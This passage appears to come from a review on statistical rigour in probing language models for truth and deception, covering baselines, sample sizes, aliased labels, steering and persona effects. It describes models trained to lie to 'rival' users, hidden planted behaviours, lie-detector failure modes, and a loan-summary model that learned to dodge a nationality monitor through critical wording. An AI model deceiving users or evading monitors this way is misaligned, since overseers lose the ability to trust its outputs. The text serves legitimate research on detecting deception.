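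*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested whether probes could tell from a Polish language model's activations if it had heard of a person, using 42 famous athletes and 42 invented names. With shuffled labels, the best layer had an average AUROC of about 0.65, and the top 5% of shuffles were above 0.72 to 0.74, depending on the model. An AUROC of 0.70 would therefore not have shown that a probe worked. With the real labels, the probes scored at least 0.99. When Brzezinka chose the layer on half of the names and tested it on the other half, the average was still at least 0.977.

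### Choosing the sign

Methods such as CCS find a direction but don't identify which end of it means "true". If researchers choose whichever sign does better on the test items, a useless probe can never score below 50%, and its expected accuracy rises to 59% on 20 items and 53% on 200. If they choose the sign as well as the layer on the same 20 items, the chance that a useless method gets at least 14 right rises from 85% to 98%. Part of the surprisingly high accuracy of Roger's random probes came from choosing signs in this way.

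This problem is easy to avoid because the sign is a single yes-or-no choice. If a probe is 80% accurate, five labelled statements from outside the test set will pick the right sign 94% of the time. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* uses only training pairs to choose the sign. A score that ignores the sign is also fair if the baseline is scored the same way, as it is in Brzezinka's shuffles.

### The same fact in ten wordings

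A common way to enlarge a test is to write each fact in several ways. Suppose researchers put 20 facts into 10 templates each, for a total of 200 statements. A probe that correctly judges a claim about Paris in one template will probably do so in the others. If each fact appears m times and results for the same fact have a correlation of ρ, then n statements are worth

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.8, the 200 statements are worth 200 / 8.2, or about 24. A score of 180 out of 200 then has an interval of roughly 72% to 97%, nearly as wide as the one for 18 out of 20. Writing 100 templates for each fact instead of 10 would raise the effective number only to 25, whereas 20 new facts in 10 templates each would double it to 49.

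Ordinary benchmarks have the same problem. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured it on MGSM, a benchmark that translates the same school mathematics questions into several languages. Treating the translations as separate questions gave a standard error of 0.86 percentage points, but the correct value was 1.62. On DROP, which has many questions about each passage of text, the correct value was about three times the naive one, as if the benchmark had only a ninth as many questions. The calculation first adds up the deviations within each group of related items:

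SE² = (1/n²) · Σ over groups of (Σ over items in the group of (score − average score))²

Clustered standard errors account for questions that share a passage by adding up the deviations within each passage before squaring. If a method gets all the questions about a passage right, or all of them wrong, the deviations have the same sign and their squared sum is large. If successes and failures are unrelated, the deviations mostly cancel. Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals with this correction are still too narrow when there are few groups. In their simulations, only a Bayesian model that included the grouping worked at every size.

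The number of items of the rarer kind can matter more than the total. Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, looked for the layer that best predicts whether a model will misuse a tool, such as by filtering job applicants according to where they live. They chose the layer for each model using 2,560 responses, from 16 scenarios in five languages with 32 repetitions. Qwen misused a tool in only two of its responses, and both came from one group of related scenarios. Bonás and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the choice of layer unreliable.

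### Comparing two methods

Suppose a new probe gets 18 of 20 items right and an older one gets 15 of the same 20. Their separate intervals overlap a great deal, but a paired comparison is more sensitive, because both probes face the same easy and hard items. Only the items on which they disagree can show which is better. Say there are five of these, and the new probe is right on four. If the probes were equally good, each disagreement would be a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 4 to 1, in either direction, is

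p = 2 × (5 + 1) / 32 = 0.375

A difference of 15 percentage points is therefore compatible with two equally good probes. The p-value can fall below 0.05 only if the probes disagree on at least six items, and if they disagree on exactly six, all six must favour the same probe. With ten times as many items and the same proportions, the disagreements would split 40 to 10 and p would be below 0.0001.

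Miller gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a difference of δ between two methods 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false positive:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · V / δ²

V is the variance of the difference between the two methods' scores on a question. If the methods get each question right or wrong and disagree on a share d of the questions, V is d − δ². For the two probes above, d is 0.25 and δ is 0.15, so n is about 80. Detecting a difference of three points at the same rate of disagreement would require about 2,200 questions.

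In Miller's example, scores can take any value between 0 and 1, and detecting a difference of three points takes 969 questions. The example sets V to 1/9, but its stated assumptions imply 1/12, which reduces the number to about 727. With either value, a test of 20 or even 200 items is too small to rank methods that differ by a few points.

### Errors too rare to appear

A monitor that watches for lies has to keep false alarms rare, since most replies are honest. Suppose a probe raises no false alarms on 100 honest items. A probe with a true false alarm rate of 3% would still get this result 4.8% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰), so the test can't rule out a rate near 3%. In general, zero errors in n items rules out error rates above about 3/n at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 honest items with no false alarms.

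If 100 out of a million replies are deceptive, a probe with a 3% false alarm rate would flag about 30,000 honest ones. Even if it caught every deceptive reply, only about one in 300 flagged replies would be deceptive.

The rule also assumes that the honest items resemble the text the monitor will see. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. One probe raised false alarms on 1.1% of ordinary short prompts but on 82% of ordinary long ones, a problem that testing on more short prompts would not have revealed.

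### What counts as one observation

The number of test items is the right sample size only for a claim about more items of the same kind. Other claims need something else to vary:

| Claim | What has to vary in the test |
|---|---|
| This probe ranks statements about cities correctly in this model | Statements about cities |
| The probe also works on other topics | Topics or datasets |
| This training procedure produces good probes | Training samples and random seeds |
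| This tool finds hidden behaviours | Behaviours and ways of planting them |
| Larger models represent truth more clearly | Models, preferably from several families |

AuditBench has 56 models and many investigations of each, but only 14 hidden behaviours, so a claim about new behaviours rests on a sample of 14. If a tool found 12 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate on comparable behaviours would be 60% to 96%. Rank truncation revealed only a few of 52 reward-model biases, but that result comes from a single model, so it can't show how often the method fails on models of that type.

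Noël shows how much a result can depend on the choice of a few prompts. Several studies measure whether a model recognises that it is being tested by taking its average activation on prompts that announce a test and subtracting its average on prompts that mention ordinary use. They then check how well the resulting direction separates other examples, and whether it does so better in larger models. Noël wrote six introductions of each type, paired them in all 36 ways, and followed them with the same tasks. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between model size and how well the direction separated examples ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, depending only on which pair of introductions was used.

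More tasks would not have helped. For a given pair of introductions, a single task already produced nearly the same direction as the full set (a cosine similarity of 0.99), while directions from different pairs of introductions had an average similarity of only 0.37. The reliability of a ranking of models is

V_model / (V_model + V_prompt/k + V_item/n + V_rest/kn)

V_model is how much models differ on average. V_prompt and V_item are how much the differences between models depend on the prompts and on the test items, and V_rest is the remaining variation. k is the number of prompt pairs and n the number of item samples. With one of each, the reliability was 0.018, where 1 would be a perfectly repeatable ranking. With unlimited items it would rise only to 0.021, because V_prompt stays the same, but with unlimited prompts it would reach 0.541. These figures come from four related models. In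 other families, reliability with a single prompt pair was between 0.05 and 0.26, but prompts mattered more than items in every family. Marks and Tegmark's truth directions also come from a difference of means, so they could depend on the wording of the training statements in the same way.

Results also vary with the random seed, which determines the starting point of training, and this variation can be large for probes more complicated than logistic regression. Kramár and colleagues trained each type of probe with 100 seeds and kept the one with the lowest error on separate validation data. Compared with a typical seed, this lowered the weighted test error by 0.008 on average, with a median of 0.003. Changing the probe's design made a larger difference. With a typical seed, the error was 0.064 for a simple linear probe and 0.025 for the best design.

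Their error bars for probes show how much the result would vary if they trained another 100 seeds and again kept the best. They calculate this by simulating 20,000 new sets of 100 from the validation and test errors of the existing seeds. They smooth the distribution first, because ordinary resampling would keep picking the same winning seed. They also used Gemini as a classifier, and its error bars show the uncertainty from having a limited number of test prompts. Probe and Gemini error bars in the same chart therefore measure different kinds of uncertainty, and neither includes the kind covered by the other.

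Test-set noise could be large for some of the probe results. All the published false alarm rates on harmless multi-turn conversations are multiples of 1/61, which suggests that the test set had only 61 such conversations. The probe that the team selected for further experiments had a rate of 11.5%, or seven of the 61. The 95% Wilson interval for that rate is 6% to 22%, and training more seeds would not narrow it.

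*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2027) charts, layer by layer, how well probes predict whether a model's answer is right. The chart's shaded bands show variation across five open models. They help in judging whether a pattern is likely to recur in a sixth model, but they give little information about how results would vary across other sets of questions. Averages over very few seeds need wide intervals. With three seeds, a 95% interval for the mean extends about 2.5 standard deviations in each direction, because three values give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation.

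### Settings, splits and controls

The simplest safeguard is to fix the settings before seeing any test results. Noël originally planned to call an effect reproducible if its sign agreed between two halves of the data at least 75% of the time. The signs agreed 70% of the time. Noël then switched to a rule that considered only the quarter of cases with the strongest effects, and the result passed. Weak effects have no stable sign, which is a plausible reason to exclude them, but Noël chose the new rule after seeing the numbers and later dropped it. In the Polish study, the detectors that need no labels clip extreme activations at a chosen level. Brzezinka tried four levels on the smallest model, and the headline results used the most favourable one. At the other three, the best layer still had an AUROC of at least 0.84, but the score at one particular layer fell from 0.94 to 0.51.

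Related items should stay on the same side of every split. Bonás and colleagues divided 108 scenarios into 35 for fitting, 16 for choosing the layer, 17 for choosing how strongly to intervene and 40 for the final test. They kept similar requests, their translations and repeated responses in the same subset. To calculate intervals, they resampled whole groups of related scenarios instead of individual responses.

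A small dataset may not have enough items for four separate sets. Nested cross-validation uses the items more efficiently. With 100 items, it works as follows:

1. Divide the items into five parts of 20, keeping related items together, and set one part aside.
2. Within the other 80, use a second round of cross-validation to choose the layer and other settings.
3. Train a probe with those settings on all 80 and score it once on the 20.
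4. Repeat the process with each of the other parts set aside, and combine the results.

Each item is tested once, and no choice depends on the items used to score it. *From Behavior to Mechanism* chose the strength of its penalty on large weights this way, and compared the accuracy at each layer with the accuracies from 200 shuffles of the labels. The five scores are not independent, because any two of the probes share most of their training data. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) ran its whole procedure on pure noise and found that cross-validated AUROCs vary more than the standard formula predicts, so it tests its results against a standard deviation 1.4 times the one the formula gives.

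Shuffled labels can also serve as a control on the probe itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can do well on such a control task only by memorising the words. Barez and colleagues give the resulting measure as

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

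A probe that scores 95% on the real task and 90% on the control has a selectivity of only 5 points, so memorisation could explain most of its accuracy. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that this control is artificially easy. In real text, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so no probe can do better there than one that ignores context and memorises words.

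The control for a truth probe has to match whatever shortcut might exist. If every held-out statement is new and unrelated to the training statements, a probe trained on shuffled labels will score 50%, and selectivity is then accuracy minus 50%. *Refit the Probe* (2026) got this result on the task of deciding whether a sequence has an even or odd number of ones, with control accuracies between 49.8% and 50.2%. But if 80% of the city statements in a dataset are true and 80% of the arithmetic statements are false, a probe that only recognises the topic would be 80% accurate. Shuffling the labels separately within each topic preserves these proportions, so the control would also score about 80%, showing that topic alone could explain the probe's accuracy. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used this type of control for positions in a chain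 of reasoning, since some positions lead to correct answers more often than others. The real probes still had an AUROC about 0.27 higher than the controls.

For methods that don't train a probe on labels, random directions provide a similar baseline. Noël took the 204 prompt pairs that Manek had used to build a direction for recognising tests, and randomly swapped which half of each pair counted as the test. The resulting directions should have been meaningless, but they reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. A classifier that only counted words could separate the two classes of test examples with an AUROC of 0.993, so even an arbitrary direction was likely to pick up some of the surface difference between them. Comparing the results with random directions or a text-only classifier detects this problem.

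None of these checks shows whether a probe works on a new kind of data. To test this, researchers have to leave whole datasets out of both training and the choice of settings. In the Gemini study, a linear probe that averaged over all tokens and was trained only on short prompts missed 14% of attacks in short prompts and 99% in long ones. Testing it on a random split of the training prompts would not have revealed the failure on long prompts.

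### Why refuting a general claim is easier

Twenty negated statements could be enough to refute the claim that a truth probe is at least 90% accurate on every kind of simple statement. If the claim were true, the probe would get 10 or fewer of them right only about seven times in a million. Supporting the claim is much harder, even for negated statements alone. A perfect score on 20 is compatible with an accuracy of 84%, and a probe needs 29 correct answers in a row to rule out an accuracy below 90% with 95% confidence. Those 29 answers would still not show how accurate the probe is on comparisons, translations or lies.

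The same calculation applies to kinds of statement. To show that a probe works on at least 90% of them, researchers would need to pick 29 kinds at random and find no failures. But there is no list of all kinds of statement, and existing datasets cover only the kinds researchers thought of. A new dataset on which the probe fails is therefore more informative than another on which it works. For example, Azaria and Mitchell's probes failed on statements containing "not", which refuted the idea that the probes had found a general truth direction.

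A small evaluation set can show that a probe doesn't work only if the probe clearly fails and researchers rule out other causes. The model may not know the answers, the labels may be wrong, or the sign of the probe may be reversed. A mediocre score on a small set is weak evidence in either direction, since 12 out of 20 is compatible with any accuracy from 39% to 78%. Even a clear failure counts only against that probe, because the activations may still contain the information.

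## The gap between predicting answers and recovering beliefs

A larger test set narrows the margin of error on a probe's score, but it can't always show what the probe measures. If two properties have the same value on every example in a training set, ten thousand such examples distinguish them no better than ten. The probes that Mallen and colleagues trained on Alice's prompts had this problem, because the correct answer was also the answer the model gave her.

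### Perfect aliasing

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied the problem with a simple game. The prompt contains a secret value, such as "The access flag is currently set to 1." The user then claims to be the model's ally or its rival and asks for the value. The model should give an ally the true value and a rival the opposite one:

| User | Secret value | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
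| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |

The model answers with one of two letters. Each prompt separately defines which value each letter stands for, so a probe can't succeed by predicting a particular letter.

Suppose one researcher fits a truth probe on the ally trials, with the secret value as the label. Another fits a probe for the prescribed answer on the same trials. They have the same activations and the same labels, so they get the same probe. Jayabahu calls this complete agreement between labels perfect aliasing. On rival trials the two labels are opposites, so the probe's two scores must add up to 1:

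AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

For example, suppose two rival trials with a secret value of 1 score 0.2 and 0.4, and two with a secret value of 0 score 0.3 and 0.9. The trial with the value 1 scores higher in only one of the four pairs, so the AUROC for truth is 0.25. The labels are reversed for the prescribed answer, so its AUROC is 0.75.

Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B on this game until it gave a false answer on every rival trial in the evaluation. At the final layer, a truth probe fitted on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials, averaged over three training runs, which means it ranked them almost perfectly backwards. The secret value could still be recovered from the same activations, because a probe fitted on ally and rival trials together, with that value as the label for both, had an AUROC of 1.000. The first probe's score alone could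 be mistaken for evidence that the model had hidden or erased the truth.

The secret value is the same as the prescribed answer when the user is an ally and the opposite when the user is a rival. A linear probe that read only the prescribed answer and the type of user could not recover the secret value for both types, so the second probe is not just the first with its sign reversed.

When two properties are perfectly aliased in the training data, a probe may follow either one on new data. Two other models learned to give every rival the same value, whatever the secret was. Probes fitted on their ally trials still ranked rival trials mostly by the truth, with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969. Even in Gemma, the probe fitted on ally trials ranked rival trials correctly at some earlier layers and went wrong only at later ones. Mallen and colleagues saw a similar change in the later layers of their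 quirky models.

The comparison between 0.006 and 1.000 has several limits. The probe fitted on both roles had about 700 training examples and the other had about 350, and Jayabahu did not compare the probes on equal numbers of examples. Fitting on both roles also requires labelled examples of deception, which developers may not have for a model they have never caught lying. Most importantly, the prompt contains the secret, so the probe may be detecting a retained copy of the input.

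To address this last point, Jayabahu wrote a version in which the model has to infer the value from two queue lengths and a rule in the prompt, for example that the value is 1 if the first queue is shorter. A probe fitted on both roles was at chance up to layer 16 and later reached 1.000, whereas a value given outright was readable by layer 4. The delay suggests that the later layers hold something the model has computed. But none of the models deceived rivals reliably in this version, so the main result still depends on secrets stated in the prompt.

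### Refitted and frozen probes

Researchers often compare prompts or models by fitting a new probe for each. A difference in scores may then come from the activations or from the probe. Jayabahu separated the two using 15 differently worded instructions for Llama-3.1-8B to deceive rivals, with the model's weights unchanged. Jayabahu fitted a probe on one wording and applied it unchanged to the other 14, and also fitted a new probe for each of those. Every probe was fitted only on ally trials.

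The frozen probe had AUROCs from 0.875 to 1.000 on rival trials, which suggests that none of the wordings reversed the model's representation of truth, even though the refitted probes' AUROCs on the same trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. For one wording, both probes were 100% accurate on held-out ally trials, but on rival trials the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986, so no test on allies could have shown which to trust. The model's behaviour could not have shown this either. Two of the wordings led it to lie to rivals about 80% of the time, but the refitted probe scored 0.998 for one and 0.080 for the other.

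Freezing a probe is not always better than refitting it. When Jayabahu applied probes from the game with a stated secret, unchanged, to the queues, the AUROC fell as low as 0.282, although new probes reached 1.000. Jayabahu recommends reporting both scores. The frozen probe's score shows whether an existing detector still works under new conditions, while the refitted probe's score shows what a researcher with new labels could recover.

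### Properties that usually accompany truth

Ordinary training sets seldom have two labels that agree on every example, but truth often goes with other properties closely enough to mislead a probe. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, built three tests that set truth against one such property:

- **Likelihood.** The prompt contains questions with wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewards them, so the model finds the next wrong answer more probable than the right one.
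- **A character's belief.** The prompt introduces a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13.
- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks the instruction, while the wrong one, "[11]", follows it.

On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the probes from earlier work ranked the answers in the compliance test worse than chance, with AUROCs from 0.03 to 0.39. The remaining probe scored 0.956 on that test but completely reversed the ranking of answers in the test of a character's belief. Chat training teaches models both to follow instructions and to be honest, and the probes had apparently learned a mixture of the two.

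To separate them, von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on simple facts and on questions that the system prompt told the model to answer incorrectly. It scored 1.000 on all three tests, but they had designed the training data to remove these confusions. A more independent test used 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. A true and a false answer each followed the same character's prompt, so the prompt could not reveal which answer was true. The new probe scored 0.976. A probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions, following Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, scored 0.438, although it had scored 0.862 when true answers followed an ordinary assistant prompt.

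Other confusions probably remain. A probe that reads Gemma 4's activations while the model answers "Did you lie?" was nearly perfect on all three special tests but scored 0.171 on the characters.

### Predicting accuracy or consistency

Training a model to predict its own accuracy raises a similar difficulty. Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, trained ten open models to estimate, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability they would give the correct option. They compared these estimates with the models' actual accuracy and with a measure of how consistently a model would give the same answer:

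consistency = 1 − H / log M

M is the number of options, and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities for them, −Σ p log p. Consistency is 0 if the model finds all the options equally likely and 1 if it is certain of one. It doesn't depend on which option is correct:

| Probabilities for A, B, C and D | Correct option | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | A | 0.97 | 0.88 |
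| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | B | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | A | 0.25 | 0 |

Before training, the confidence that models stated in words had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the average correlation on topics left out of the training data was 0.73. This increase may not show a large gain in self-knowledge, because most of the models' estimates followed consistency more closely than accuracy on science and medicine. On new medical topics, the estimates of the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The model was often highly confident on questions it almost always got wrong, and it never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the rate for guessing among four options.

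On arithmetic, where the test topics resembled the training topics, the same model's estimates correlated at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. Yax and colleagues found that models learned to track consistency early in training, and that this ability carried over to other datasets. The models learned to track accuracy later, and only for questions close to the training data.

In better models, predicting correct answers may be harder to distinguish from recovering beliefs, because the answer a competent model gives consistently is usually right. The two can be told apart only on questions the model gets confidently wrong, and these become rarer as the model improves.

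The results also show why accuracy is an imperfect test of whether a method recovers a model's beliefs. If a model has learned a falsehood and treats it as true, a method that reads its beliefs faithfully should report the falsehood, but scoring against the correct answers will count that as a mistake. High confidence in a repeated wrong answer might therefore reflect a false belief. But repeating an answer consistently doesn't show that a model believes it, since the models that answer Bob repeat errors even though they can still compute the correct answers.

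### What would make an internal state a belief

Economists can elicit people's beliefs by paying them for accurate forecasts. A language model can't receive the money, so Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking for beliefs in its internals. They give four conditions a representation must meet for calling it a "belief" to help explain the model's behaviour: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

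Accuracy matters because true beliefs should help explain why a model succeeds. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language. An interpreter starts by assuming that the speaker is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining, and only later looks for mistaken beliefs. Many probes meet this condition on simple facts. But researchers can test accuracy only on questions with settled answers, where truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online. Azaria and Mitchell's probes fell from over 80% accuracy to between 40% and 60% on negated statements, and researchers could respond by adding negations to their datasets. It is harder to find statements that are true and well known to the model but that most people reject.

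Coherence requires the extracted beliefs to fit together. The belief that a cup is to the right of a dog should match the belief that the dog is to the left of the cup. Researchers can check this without an answer key. For example, nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a probe should not accept both "even" and "odd". Current probes do only moderately well. They can handle "not" if their training data include it, but Bürger and colleagues' detector was only 75% accurate on statements with "and" and "or". Coherence also can't identify the model's beliefs on its own, because a probe could instead pick up what most Westerners believe, which may be about as coherent.

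A direction that pointed towards truth for cities and away from it for arithmetic would not meet the uniformity condition. The probe that Ying and colleagues trained on all their domains together comes closest to meeting it. Their narrower probes did not generalize to sycophantic lies, and Jayabahu's frozen probes failed on the queues, even though both games require the same kind of yes-or-no value.

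The evidence is weakest for use, which researchers can establish only by changing the representation and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes too.

### Testing use by adding and removing directions

A steering test adds a direction to a model's activations and checks whether its answers change. In LLaMA-2, adding Marks and Tegmark's difference-of-means direction made the model label false statements as true. But when Jayabahu steered the Gemma model that always lied to rivals, adding the direction from the probe fitted on both roles produced at most two truthful answers in 1,000 at the layers and strengths tested. This direction predicted the truth better than the one fitted only on allies, but it had less influence on the answers of a model that was merely instructed to deceive. On trials with the value 1, that model's rate of truthful answers ranged from 37% to 52% with the direction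 fitted on both roles, and from 16% to 93% with the one fitted only on allies.

Even the larger effect is hard to interpret. Jayabahu pushed every trial the same way, so the direction may simply have made the model favour one value, whatever the secret was.

Researchers use a removal test to check whether a behaviour depends on a direction. They subtract the part of each activation that lies along the direction, as WeightWatch can do, then run the remaining layers and compare the model's answers with its usual ones. For example, if the direction is (1, 0), removing it turns an activation of (3, 1) into (0, 1).

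Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, studied models that speak as a European scholar living in 1500. Without the persona, models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo families called 3% to 6% of that era's false beliefs true. With it, they called 41% to 89% true, and the readings of truth probes also moved towards "true". Removing the truth directions reduced the persona's effect by only 0% to 13%, which suggests that the persona doesn't change the answer mainly by changing the truth representation.

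For example, a persona might raise the share of falsehoods a model accepts from 5% to 65%, an effect of 60 points. If the share falls to 59% after removal, the effect is 54 points, a reduction of 10%. The model still accepts most of the falsehoods, so most of the persona's influence on the answer must come through something other than what was removed.

Ghosh also fitted a truth probe where the model produces its answer. The probe's readings correlated with the model's answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but removing the probe's direction reduced the effect by only 1% to 18%. A probe can therefore predict answers well from a signal that contributes little to them.

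A model may use information about truth even if removing a truth direction has little effect on its answers. Suppose it stores whether a statement is true along two directions, as (1, 1) for true and (−1, −1) for false, and answers according to the sign of the sum. Removing the first direction leaves (0, 1) or (0, −1), so the sign doesn't change, although the model was using both directions. The information may also have reached other tokens before the removal, or take a form that no linear probe can find. Ghosh tested only linear probes and is more confident about the effect than about its mechanism.

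A large effect can also mislead if removing the direction damages the model in general. Researchers can check for this by removing random directions and by asking unrelated questions, whose answers should stay the same.

### Which character holds the belief

Ghosh's scholar raises the question of whether a persona changes what a model represents as true or only what it says. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), Sturgeon, Africa and Black compared several ways of giving a model the views of historical figures such as Darwin. Their main test used falsehoods that the figure would probably have accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves". They rescaled truth-probe scores so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1.

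They also tested how firmly the models held these views. They had a model state a falsehood, then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In another test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the falsehood, to see whether the model would reason from it. The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training | Rise in truth score | Falsehoods defended | Falsehoods used in reasoning |
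|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Narrow harmful training | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Open Character Training is a longer procedure in which the model learns from a written description of a character and from its own reflections in that role. The last row is for emergent misalignment, where training on narrow material such as bad medical advice makes a model broadly harmful. Its falsehoods differ from those in the other rows and include denials of historical atrocities, so it is only loosely comparable with them.

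After training on answers in character, the model spoke fluently as Darwin but usually withdrew his errors when challenged, often without leaving the role. The probe scores fit this behaviour, averaging 0.43 for falsehoods accepted in the persona's era and 0.86 for true statements the person would also have accepted. Models were also more likely to defend falsehoods with higher scores. They defended about 7% of those scoring one standard deviation below the mean and 27% of those scoring one standard deviation above it. The relationship was weak, but it went in the same direction for 14 of the 15 personas.

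Two studies found that role-play moved probe readings of the persona's falsehoods towards "true", but they draw different conclusions. Ghosh reports that the readings follow the persona. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that ordinary role-play barely affects them, because the falsehoods stayed closer to ordinary false statements than to true ones. Their probe also read statements placed in the user's message, and von Klinski and colleagues object that the model might never have made those statements itself.

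A belief may belong to only one of the characters a model can play. In *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?*, researchers trained Qwen3-32B on documents claiming that Qwen3 believes a particular falsehood. The model acted as if it believed the falsehood when the system prompt called it Qwen3, but not otherwise. The effect was weaker for false beliefs that would harm the user.

*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that a trait such as assertiveness has a different representation in each persona. A probe fitted on the ordinary assistant may therefore work less well when the model adopts another persona.

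Researchers may therefore be unable to say what a model believes until they specify a character. von Klinski and colleagues choose the ordinary assistant. They define its default belief as the position it takes consistently when it has no incentive to lie, and check this by sampling five answers to each question. If the model plays a conspiracy theorist and claims that the Moon landing was staged, the claim counts as a lie, even though it fits the role. This definition gives clear labels, but because it depends on what the assistant says, it can't reveal anything that the assistant itself conceals, and it would classify a human simulator's answers as honest.

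### Labelling examples as honest or deceptive

Detecting deception requires labels for intentions as well as beliefs. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers don't yet have the examples they need. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve something.

It is hard to distinguish strategic deception from habit. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play might be trying to mislead its owner, or it might have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who clearly doesn't believe it, habit becomes the more likely explanation. Smith and colleagues think that a model trained to give wrong answers to users with a certain name is probably also giving a learned response. The same doubt applies to the quirky models and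 to Jayabahu's game, since a model can lie to every rival without considering what the rival will believe.

A harder case is a model that summarised loan applications for another copy of itself, which made the decision. Training rewarded the model for favouring applicants of some nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe disfavoured applicants more critically. The critical language could be a plan to deceive the monitor or a habit that training happened to reinforce. Researchers could try to tell which by changing what the model believes about its reader, for instance by telling it that the reader already knows every applicant's nationality.

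Role-play also makes deception tests harder to interpret. Chat assistants seldom deceive people unprompted, so researchers often write a fictional scenario that encourages deception. The model may then be trying to mislead someone, or it may be playing a deceptive character because it interprets the scenario as an instruction to do so. A detector that responds to fiction would do well on such tests without detecting any intent to deceive.

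A prompt may also change what the model believes. Researchers might label an answer deceptive because it contradicts what the model said in another conversation, when the model was honest in both. The persona studies are relevant to this problem but do not solve it. A model that retracts a claim when challenged probably did not believe it firmly, but chat models also give in when users dispute things the models know.

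Smith and colleagues consider five workarounds and expect each to help somewhat, but not enough on its own:

| Workaround | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|
| Look for statements the model believes are false, and ignore its intentions | Researchers still have to establish what it believes in that context |
| Take labels from the model's written reasoning | This is sound for current models but may not remain so |
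| Fine-tune test models to deceive | Their beliefs and motives are about as hard to establish as those of other models |
| Collect deception that occurs naturally | Researchers have to infer the motive afterwards |
| Train on simple deception and hope the detector works on complex cases | Testing this requires complex cases with reliable labels |

The last workaround has often succeeded elsewhere in machine learning, so a detector might work even if nobody could yet prove it. But its developers would be relying on generalization from easy cases to hard ones without a hard test set to check it.

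### Whether a detector has to settle what belief is

A safety tool arguably doesn't need a theory of belief. Smith and colleagues themselves think that a deception detector with any signal at all could reduce risk, for example by alerting people to suspicious behaviour. Von Klinski and colleagues point out that a false statement can harm a user whether the model is lying or role-playing. Sturgeon and colleagues use "belief" only as shorthand for what their probes and behavioural tests measure.

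This reply is convincing where people can check a sample of the answers. If a probe catches 90% of false medical claims in a large, representative test, a hospital can use it without knowing whether it measures belief, likelihood or something else. The hospital would only have to repeat the test when the model or the patients' questions changed.

This argument is less convincing for questions that nobody can label. Developers would have to trust the probe based on its performance on other questions, which is reasonable only if it still tracks truth when the properties that usually accompany truth do not. They can leave the definition of belief open, but they still have to rule out other properties the probe might be tracking. They can do this by testing it on cases where those properties disagree with truth, as Jayabahu did with rivals and von Klinski and colleagues did with square brackets.

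Human opinion is the hardest property to rule out. Researchers can test a probe on common misconceptions, where they know the right answer and most people get it wrong. This would expose a probe that follows popular opinion, but not one that follows expert opinion. To detect that, researchers would need questions on which the experts are wrong and the model is right, and they would have to know the answers themselves.
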